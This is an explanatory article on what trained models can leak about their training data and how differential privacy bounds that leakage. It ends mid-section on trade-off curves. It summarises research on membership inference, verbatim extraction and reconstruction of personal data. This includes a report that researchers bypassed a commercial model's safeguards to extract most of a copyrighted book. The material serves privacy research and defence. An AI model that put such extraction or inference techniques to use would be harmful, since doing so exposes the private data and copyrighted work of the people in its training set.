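# Differential privacy in trained models: what epsilon and delta measure and what they cost in accuracy

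## What can a trained model reveal about its training data?

Trained models retain information about particular examples in their training data, and people with access to a model can sometimes extract it. Differential privacy addresses this risk by setting a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any single record in the data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics about groups of people. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues published a practical way to apply it to neural networks, where the result is the finished model. The method adds random noise to the computation, which makes the model less accurate, so anyone who uses it has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy.

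### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly these probabilities fit a large body of text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

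The gradient for a training example is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its gradient lowers the loss on that example. In practice, the computer averages the gradients over a batch of examples and makes one such move, called a step. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch. *VaultGemma* (2025), by the VaultGemma Team at Google, describes training a language model with one billion parameters for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in an average batch. The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence was used roughly four times.

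Each example in a batch contributes to the average gradient and so has some influence on the final parameters. For most examples that influence is tiny and in the same direction as that of thousands of similar ones. But a model can learn what is distinctive about an unusual example only from that example. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes memorisation as the model giving unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, a sign that the parameters encode information about it. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Feldman that when data contain many rare cases, as natural data do, a model has to memorise some individual labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

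### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This is the least an outsider can learn about a record, but it can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), they trained imitations of a target model, some with a given record and some without it, and used the differences in output to infer whether the target was trained on that record.

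Two rates describe how good such a test is. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. A test that flags people at random has two equal rates and gives no information about who is a member. Suppose the hospital trained on 1,000 patients, and someone runs the test on all 100,000 inhabitants of the town, including the patients. The test flags 500 of the patients, a true positive rate of 50%, and 990 of the other 99,000 people, a false positive rate of 1%. About two out of three people it flags were never in the data. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the test would flag only about ten people by mistake, and about 98% of its flags would be correct. Researchers therefore care most about how many members a test finds when its false positive rate is very low.

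Most membership inference attacks give each record a score, and moving the cut-off changes both the true-positive and false-positive rates. A common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Membership inference attacks on language models work, but their success is modest. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. Under ordinary conditions, with one epoch and a dataset matched to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The attack did better when training data was repeated.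 The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset, and 0.744 for the same design trained twice on half the data.

Records vary widely around averages like these. Of the 1,000 sequences that the attack scored highest against one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Longer sequences and those that came late in training tended to be easier to detect. A low average is therefore a poor guide to how easily an unusual record can be detected.

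### Verbatim extraction

A model can also reproduce its training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model would output passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Researchers have since extracted much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without any bypass, and GPT-4.1 produced 4%. These figures come from the best runs. Most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books yielded a tenth of the book or less.

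A capable model can sometimes complete a training passage correctly without having memorised it, because the text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by prompting a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, with passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and comparable passages from articles written later. Over the next ten tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. Over fifty tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and guessing explains very little of the extraction at that length.

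A failed extraction does not show that a model has memorised nothing. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Some memorised passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹, so generating one at a thousand tries a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, an attacker may be able to tell that an example was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues identified 713 training examples this way, but none was practically extractable; the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts.

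### Reconstruction

Someone who runs a membership test already has a record and wants to know whether it was used to train the model. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers a record, or part of one, that they don't have. Levi and Dagan count verbatim extraction as a form of reconstruction, but the term also covers piecing a record together from the probabilities a model computes, even if the model never prints the record unprompted.

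Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested how much personal information such a model reveals. They built datasets from medical and legal questions, gave each user an invented name, email address, city and date of birth, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. They then looked at the model's ranked guesses about a named person. When the model was given only a name from the medical data, the right email address was among its first 50 guesses 15.9% of the time. The figure was 7.9% before fine-tuning, because an email address often follows from a name, so the difference came from the private data. For the person's city, the figures were 15.7% after fine-tuning and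 11.1% before. An attacker who held the person's record with the personal details blanked out found the city 22.6% of the time, against 8.0% before fine-tuning. Dates of birth hardly leaked. The gains are moderate, but the 14-billion-parameter version of the model leaked email addresses more readily.

In theory, an attacker with an accurate enough membership test can use it to reconstruct the training set. If the attacker has a finite list of possible records, they can run the test on each one and keep those it identifies as members, provided that false positives are rare enough not to swamp the result. For 1,000 training records and a tolerance of about 1%, Levi and Dagan's theorem uses a list of 100 million candidates and needs a false positive rate of around one in ten billion. The theorem doesn't predict what would happen with deployed models, because its setting favours the attacker,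 who also gets to design the distribution that the data come from. It does show that membership inference, which sounds mild, is not strictly separate from the more severe leak of reconstruction.

### Names, filters and aggregates

Organisations that train on personal data commonly remove names and other identifiers first, but the removal is imperfect. When Furukawa and Oprea ran a widely used open-source tool over their datasets, it missed nearly half the mentions of locations. Removing identifiers also hurt performance. On tasks that legitimately needed personal details, such as editing a user's email, the model trained on scrubbed medical data left placeholders in more than a third of its answers.

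Even after every identifier is stripped from a text, the rest can identify its writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match pseudonymous online profiles that belonged to the same person. At a setting where 90% of claimed matches were correct, their system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites a result in which a similar pipeline re-identified 9 of 33 scientists in an interview dataset from Anthropic. A model trained on stripped text still takes in the remaining clues, and how much they reveal depends on what else an attacker knows, which the person stripping the text cannot foresee.

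An output filter that blocks exact copies of training data does nothing about inexact ones. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) documents this for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, whose filter let memorised code through when it differed superficially from the original, sometimes without anyone trying to evade the filter. Furukawa and Oprea observe that such defences restrict the model's output but leave the memorisation in place. These filters offer no protection once a company publishes the model's parameters. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) had only a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, and used the difference to choose public documents similar to the fine-tuning data. For a news-sorting task, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy,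 against 65% for documents chosen at random and 88% for the real data. The method recovered the general character of the dataset, not any individual's record, but it used no model outputs, so an output filter could not have prevented it.

Totals and averages are not necessarily safe to release, even though they describe no one in particular. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed why in 2003, and Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, credit this discovery with leading directly to the definition of differential privacy.

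Suppose a data holder has a secret yes or no for each of 100 people, and answers questions of the form "how many people in this group are a yes?" with an error of up to 5. An attacker gets an answer for every possible group and writes down any list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5. That list is wrong about at most 20 people. If it were wrong about more, then more than 10 of the errors would run in the same direction, such as a no on the list where the truth is yes. The group made up of exactly those people would have a true count above 10 and a count of zero on the list. No single answer is within 5 of both, so the list would not have fit all the answers.

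Asking about every possible group among 100 people takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, too many to ask in practice. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of people. It recovers almost all the secrets if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of people, which for a million people means well below 1,000.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that this result does not make every database uniquely recoverable, and that answers to some kinds of question, such as simple histograms, do not reveal enough to rebuild the data. But real tables can reveal enough. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, Abowd and colleagues used 34 published tables from the 2010 US census to rebuild people's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every rebuilt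 record was correct in 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people. Some researchers criticised the exercise, and the blog *Ted is writing things* attributes part of the dispute to how few technical details the Census Bureau first released. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 products.

Preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe a data holder who deletes a random half of the records and computes every statistic from the rest. No attacker can then recover three quarters of the secrets, since half of them are gone, but the statistics may still expose everyone in the remaining half. A trained model is also an aggregate, built from averaged gradients, and its users can query it as often as they like.

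### With your record and without it

Stripping, filtering and averaging each block some routes to the data, but they protect it only until someone finds another route. Differential privacy starts by comparing two datasets, identical except that only one contains your record, rather than by listing routes. Training is partly random, mainly because the method adds noise but also because batches are chosen by chance, so each dataset can produce a range of models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy guarantees that any model, and anything that anyone could compute from it, is almost as probable without your record as with it.

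If a model is trained with differential privacy, a membership test can add little to what an attacker already knows about whether your record was in the training data, however the test is designed. If the model recites your phone number, it would have been almost as likely to do so without your record. The model can still learn general patterns, because they also appear in other people's records. For example, it could learn from a million other patients that smoking damages the lungs, and then draw conclusions about you as a smoker. This is not a leak under differential privacy, because your own record made almost no difference to those conclusions. The strength of the protection depends on how small that difference is, which epsilon and delta measure.

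## What do epsilon and delta mean?

Epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) are the two numbers in the formal definition of differential privacy. Epsilon limits the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without one record. Delta is a small amount of probability by which the outcome may exceed that limit. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs.

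### The definition, symbol by symbol

The mechanism M is any procedure that takes a dataset and produces a partly random result. For a trained model, the mechanism is the whole training run and the output is the finished parameters. The probabilities come only from the randomness that M uses, such as coin flips or added noise. The data are fixed, so the guarantee needs no assumption about what people's records look like or what an attacker already knows. A procedure without any randomness cannot meet the definition unless its output is the same for every dataset.

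D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, meaning they differ in one privacy unit, such as one document or all of one person's data. Usually one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, but some researchers instead compare datasets of equal size in which one record differs. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism's ε can be up to twice as large under the replacement rule as under the add-or-remove rule. The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so adding a record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an outcome by much.

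S can be any set of outputs, for example all the models that would complete your name with your phone number. The definition has to cover sets because a mechanism can reveal your data even if each single output is very improbable. Suppose a mechanism published your record next to a random number of 100 digits. Each output would have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far below any δ in use, so no single output would violate the definition. But the set of all outputs that contain your record would have a probability of 1 if you are in the data and 0 if you are not.

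The factor e^ε, where e is about 2.718, is the largest allowed ratio between the two probabilities. It is 1 when ε is 0, about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. When someone uses the data repeatedly, these limits multiply, so it is convenient to write them as exponents, which add.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published the definition with ε alone in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), calling it ε-indistinguishability. Their 2017 journal version credits Michael Schroeder with suggesting the name "differential privacy". Later in 2006, *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues) added δ, which was needed to cover noise from a normal distribution. A guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy.

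Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities is much stricter than limiting their difference. The 2006 paper on sensitivity gives the example of a mechanism that picks one record at random and publishes it. In a dataset of a million people, changing your record shifts the probability of any outcome by at most one in a million, but every run exposes somebody. The probability that your record is published is one in a million if you are in the data and zero if you are not, so no finite ε can bound the ratio.

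Cryptographers usually want any leak to be negligible, but ε cannot be that small if the output is to be useful. Any dataset of N records can be turned into any other dataset of the same size by N replacements, and each replacement changes the log of an outcome's probability by at most a small multiple of ε. If ε is far below 1/N, the total change is close to zero, so the mechanism would produce nearly the same results from any data.

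### Randomised response

A survey technique from 1965 is one of the simplest differentially private mechanisms. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have taken illegal drugs. Each person flips a coin out of the researcher's sight. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs therefore says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4.

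Here the neighbouring datasets differ in one person's true answer. That person is three times as likely to give either answer if it is true as if it is false. Everyone else's answers have the same probabilities in both cases. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0. A person who said yes can plausibly deny having taken drugs, because a quarter of those who never did also say yes.

Stanley Warner introduced the technique in *Randomized Response* (1965), using a spinner instead of coins. The spinner pointed to one of two groups, and respondents said only whether it had pointed to their own. A spinner that points to one of the groups three quarters of the time gives the same statistics as two coins.

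The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have taken drugs. If the true share is π, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + π/2, so the researcher doubles the observed share and subtracts 1/2. If 400 people out of 1,000 say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 30%.

The coins make this estimate less precise. Suppose half the population has taken drugs and the researcher wants an estimate with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Warner calculated that the researcher needs about 100 people if they all answer a direct question truthfully, and about 400 with the randomised method. People tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so they do so less often when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.1 the probability is 52.5%, and the same precision requires about 40,000 people. For small ε, the standard deviation of the estimated number of people is roughly √N/ε, so halving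 ε doubles the error.

Privacy can also make a survey more accurate, since people sometimes lie when their answers aren't protected. Warner worked through a case with 1,000 respondents in which 60% belong to one group, and a tenth of the other 40% falsely claim to belong to it when asked directly. If everyone follows the randomised procedure honestly, a version with a 70% chance of a true answer, which is an ε of about 0.85, has a mean squared error 15% lower than direct questioning.

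### Privacy loss

The privacy loss of an output y is the log of the ratio between its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets:

ℓ(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] )

If the output is continuous, probability densities replace probabilities. A positive loss means the output is evidence for D, a negative loss means it is evidence for D′, and a loss of zero means it does not help to tell them apart. In randomised response, if D is the dataset in which a person's true answer is yes, a reported "yes" has a loss of ln 3 and a reported "no" has a loss of −ln 3.

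Epsilon is a limit set before the mechanism runs, whereas the privacy loss depends on the output. The blogger Ted describes the loss as the "actual ε value" for that output. Because the output is random, the loss has a probability distribution. If δ is 0, no output may have a loss above ε for any pair of neighbouring datasets. If δ is above 0, larger losses are possible, and the tail of the loss distribution determines how large δ must be. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) accordingly presents differential privacy as a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

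### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

Randomised response protects people even from the researcher, who never sees a true answer. If people trust a data holder with their true answers, the data holder can add noise once, to the total, and the result is much more accurate.

Even a total over many people needs some noise. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an attacker who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named Mr. X have it. Subtracting one exact answer from the other reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

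The amount of noise the data holder needs depends on the quantity's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change its value. A count has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing a person changes it by at most 1. A sum of incomes, each capped at £100,000, has a sensitivity of £100,000. Sensitivity depends on the question and is the maximum over every possible dataset, so the amount of noise reveals nothing about the actual data.

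Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proved that adding noise from the Laplace distribution gives pure differential privacy. The distribution's density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is its scale, so it is highest at zero and falls by the same factor with each equal step away from zero. The standard deviation is √2 times b. To achieve a given ε, the data holder sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε.

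For a count, the scale is 1/ε. Suppose the true count is 300 with you and 299 without you, and the published figure is 302.4. The noise was then 2.4 if you are in the data and 3.4 if you are not. These values are 1 apart, so with a scale of 1/ε, their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The same is true of any other figure that could have been published, so the loss never exceeds ε and δ is 0.

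This kind of noise defeats the attack on Mr. X. If the data holder answers each of the two questions with ε = 0.5, the noise in the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 4, while the attacker is trying to tell whether the true difference is 0 or 1. Together, the two answers have an ε of up to 1, because privacy losses add up across uses of the data.

Laplace noise doesn't grow with the dataset, so it matters less as the number of people rises. In a survey of 1,000 people of whom 300 have taken drugs, the two coins produce an estimate with a standard deviation of 27 people. Laplace noise with the same ε of ln 3 has a standard deviation of 1.3 people, which makes it about 21 times as accurate. Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Different algorithms can satisfy it with the same ε, so ε alone doesn't determine how much accuracy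 is lost.

### Gaussian noise

Laplace noise works badly for the long lists of numbers that training produces, because the noise on each entry has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes that one record can make across all the entries. Gaussian noise, which comes from a normal distribution, only has to scale with the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose one record can change each of a billion entries by the same tiny amount, and the length of the change is 1. The absolute changes then add up to about 31,600. For ε = 1, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 44,700 on every entry, while Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 4 if δ is about three in a million.

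No amount of Gaussian noise can achieve δ = 0. In a normal distribution, the ratio between the density at one point and at a point slightly further out grows with distance from the centre. If the noise lands g standard deviations from zero, in the direction in which your record shifts the result, the privacy loss is μg + μ²/2, where μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Large values of g are rare, but g has no maximum, so the loss can exceed any ε, whereas Laplace noise keeps it at or below ε.

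Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to a count gives a μ of 0.25. The privacy loss then exceeds 1 if the noise is more than 3.875 standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in 19,000 runs.

The exact δ for each ε comes from Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The formula is based on the set S that comes closest to breaking the definition. This set contains exactly the outputs with a loss above ε, because any other output adds at least as much to the right side of the inequality as to the left. The first Φ is the probability of this set with your record, and the second is its probability without your record. δ must be at least the first probability minus e^ε times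 the second.

The same noisy count satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ at once:

| ε | Smallest δ for a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

All rows in this table are equally correct and describe the same amount of noise, so an ε without its δ is not very informative about a Gaussian mechanism. People normally fix δ first and then report the corresponding ε.

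A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but it can also meet that definition when its loss exceeds ε more often. Many explanations describe δ as the probability that the loss exceeds ε. Clément Canonne uses this shorthand in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (2021) but notes that it is not quite right. An output whose loss L is above ε adds only a fraction of its probability to δ, namely 1 − e^(ε−L), which is about a tenth when L is 0.1 above ε. This is why the count has a δ of 2.9 in a million at ε = 1, even though its loss exceeds 1 about 53 times in a million.

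Textbooks have long given a simpler rule, which sets the standard deviation to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Its proof covers only ε up to 1. Within that range, the rule meets the privacy guarantee but adds more noise than necessary. For the count at ε = 1, it gives a standard deviation of 5.1 when 4 is enough, and Balle and Wang found that exact calibration removes at least a third of the noise variance.

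For large ε, the textbook rule adds too little noise, because its noise shrinks in proportion to 1/ε while the noise that the guarantee requires shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ε. The average privacy loss is μ²/2, so if μ²/2 were larger than ε, the loss would exceed ε in more than half of all runs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, calculated that for δ = 10⁻⁵ the rule fails once ε is above about 8.4. They listed a dozen papers from 2014 to 2018 that had used the textbook rule or its 2006 predecessor at values of ε where it fails. In one of them, with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise was 0.485 times the sensitivity, slightly below the required 0.500, so the stated guarantee did not hold.

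### Two ways to spend the same delta

Two mechanisms can have the same δ and fail in very different ways. For example, a mechanism could publish each record in a dataset, name included, with probability δ. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues object to this "lottery" philosophy, which sacrifices a few people's privacy on every run. Yet the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0. Your record is published with probability δ if you are in the data and never if you are not, and nothing else about the output depends on you. Adding or removing your record therefore changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ.

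The count with Gaussian noise has a δ of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1. A lottery with the same δ exposes your record completely, with an infinite privacy loss, about three times in a million runs. The noisy count's loss exceeds 1 more often than that, but hardly ever by much. It exceeds 2 with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and even then the published figure would typically be only seven or eight times as probable with your record as without it. Canonne points out that the algorithms people use resemble the noisy count, so the sudden total failures that the definition permits don't happen in practice.

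Different kinds of mechanism can have the same (ε, δ), so a cautious data holder chooses a δ that would be acceptable even for the lottery, which publishes each of the N records independently with probability δ. On average, it publishes δ × N records. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, each person's risk seems negligible, but the lottery publishes an average of one record per run and has a 63% chance of publishing at least one. With δ a hundred times smaller, that chance is about 1%. So δ should be far below 1/N.

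Even then, the definition allows a catastrophic leak if it is rare enough. Ted gives the example of an algorithm that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ, which is also differentially private with ε = 0. Ted thinks accepting such a risk can be reasonable if δ is tiny, and compares it to the lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, about one in 10,000.

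With Gaussian noise, making δ tiny takes little extra noise. For the count at ε = 1, raising the standard deviation from 4 to 6 cuts δ from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of almost 70,000.

### Computing on the output

Any result computed from a differentially private output has the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the data again. Researchers call this property post-processing, and it follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose a program takes a model's parameters as input. Its result lands in a certain set exactly when the parameters belong to the set of parameters that lead there. This set of parameters is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality holds for the program's result with the same ε and δ. If the program uses its own random numbers, the same argument works for each possible draw, and hence for their average.

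The guarantee therefore covers every answer the model gives, however many questions people ask. It still holds if the company publishes the parameters, and it applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker with other datasets and unlimited computing power cannot increase ε or δ.

Post-processing can also recover some accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee. A data holder can round a noisy count to a whole number or replace a negative count with zero. Balle and Wang use the known distribution of the noise to remove part of it. If the true values follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread as the noise, dividing every noisy value by two halves the expected squared error.

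The guarantee covers only what the mechanism releases, not later uses of the training records. If a company trains a private model and then fine-tunes it on the same records without noise, the fine-tuned model is not private. If the company also adds noise during fine-tuning, the total ε and δ have to account for both steps. If an engineer shares the private model's exact loss on each training example, the model's ε does not apply to those losses.

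## How much deniability does a given epsilon leave?

Epsilon limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether your record was in its training data. If δ is 0, seeing the model multiplies the odds that your record was there by at most e^ε.

### From epsilon to a probability

Suppose an attacker believes, before seeing the model, that your record is in the training data with probability p. The odds are then p/(1 − p), which is 1 to 1 if p is 50% and 1 to 99 if p is 1%. Suppose the attacker also knows all the other records. Only two datasets are then possible, D with your record and D′ without it. Once the attacker sees the output y, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives

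new odds = p/(1 − p) × Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y]

The logarithm of the last factor is the privacy loss of y, which pure differential privacy keeps between −ε and ε. So the odds cannot rise or fall by more than a factor of e^ε. An attacker who is unsure about the other records has to average both probabilities over the possible datasets, but the ratio of the averages cannot exceed the largest individual ratio. This assumes that the attacker's guesses about the other records don't depend on whether yours is present.

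Converting the odds back gives a highest possible probability of p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε):

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

With ε = 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing. With ε = 2, a strong suspicion can become much stronger, but someone the attacker initially gave a 1% chance of being in the data still has at least a 93% chance of not being in it. With ε = 8, the limit guarantees almost no deniability in either case.

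These are worst cases, and most outputs reveal less. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with repeated randomised response in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. Suppose someone who has taken drugs answers the survey question twice with the two-coin method. Each answer has an ε of ln 3, so the total is ln 9 and a suspicion of 50% can rise to 90%. It rises that far if both answers are yes, which has a probability of 9/16. If the answers contradict each other (probability 6/16), the suspicion stays at 50%, and if both are no (probability 1/16), it falls to 10%.

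### What delta changes

If δ is above 0, some outputs can raise the odds by more than a factor of e^ε, but large excesses are rare. An output that raises the odds by a factor of 2e^ε or more adds at least half of its probability to δ, so the total probability of such outputs is at most 2δ when your record is in the data. For the count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, where δ is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1, this bound limits the probability that the odds rise by more than a factor of 5.4 to about six in a million. The actual probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

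This argument again assumes that the attacker knows all the other records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, allowed the attacker any beliefs about the whole dataset. They compared the probability an attacker gives to any statement after seeing the real output with the probability the same attacker would give if a blank default had replaced your record. For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, they proved that these probabilities differ by at most e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(Nδ) for all N people at once, except with probability 4√(Nδ).

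The theorem requires δ to be below about ε²/N, which is stricter than the usual advice to keep it below 1/N. For a million people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the gap is at most 0.35, except with a probability of 0.4%. Once ε is above about 0.23, the formula gives a limit larger than 1, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore shows that a small δ does little harm when ε is small, but it gives no useful bound for ε values such as 1 or 8.

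It also assumes that the attacker's beliefs are sound, meaning that the real dataset is a random draw from them. Kifer and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. All 100 people in a dataset are Hispanic, including a woman called Jessie. An attacker is certain that the other 99 are not Hispanic and gives Jessie a 1% chance of being so. The data holder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the count of Hispanic people and publishes 101.3. The attacker believes the true count is 0 or 1, so the noise must have been 101.3 or 100.3. Both are extremely unlikely, but the density at 100.3 is higher by a factor of e^100.8, so the attacker becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic. Without her record, the attacker would have stayed at 1%. Kifer and colleagues regard this as a perceived breach, not a real one, because it comes from a false belief that the attacker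 should have abandoned after seeing the published count. Laplace noise would have kept the change in the attacker's odds within a factor of e^ε even here.

### Limits on true and false positives

The definition also limits membership tests directly. A test takes the finished model and either flags your record as a member or doesn't. Let S be the set of models that lead it to flag your record. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of S when your record is in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of S when it is not. Putting S into the definition gives

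TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the models that do not lead to a flag, with the two datasets swapped. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, or

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

Kifer and colleagues credit the version without δ to Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou, who published it in 2010, and the version with δ to Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath.

With a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the highest possible true positive rate is 1.1% for ε = 0.1, 2.7% for ε = 1 and 7.4% for ε = 2. For ε = 8, the first inequality gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%, and the second gives 99.97%. The first inequality becomes useful again at lower false positive rates. At 0.01%, a test can find at most 30% of members even if ε is 8.

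The hospital test described earlier found 50% of patients at a false positive rate of 1%. If δ is negligible and the attacker knows nothing else that sets patients apart from their neighbours, the test can perform this well only if ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Privacy audits use the same reasoning to calculate a lower bound on ε from the success of an attack.

Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, consider a membership test's precision, the share of records flagged as members that really are members, when members and non-members are equally common. Pure differential privacy limits this precision to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same as the highest probability in the table for a starting point of 50%.

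Kasiviswanathan and Smith warn against summarising these inequalities by saying that a test flags members and non-members at about the same rate. That summary would also fit a definition that limited only the difference between the two rates, and such a definition would permit the mechanism described earlier that publishes one randomly chosen record. They also objected that Wasserman and Zhou's result held only if people's records were independent, but Kifer and colleagues later proved that the same limits hold however the other records are distributed.

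### The trade-off curve

An attacker can lower a test's false positive rate by flagging fewer records, but the test then misses more members. The share of members it misses is the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate. A mechanism's trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate. The best test flags your record when the output's privacy loss is above a cut-off, and moving the cut-off traces out the curve. If the output did not depend on your record, the two error rates would always add up to 1.

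Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proposed using such a curve as the privacy guarantee itself. A mechanism meets the guarantee if no test against it, for any pair of neighbouring datasets, does better than the curve. Their most useful example is Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP. It guarantees that inferring membership is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is

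f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

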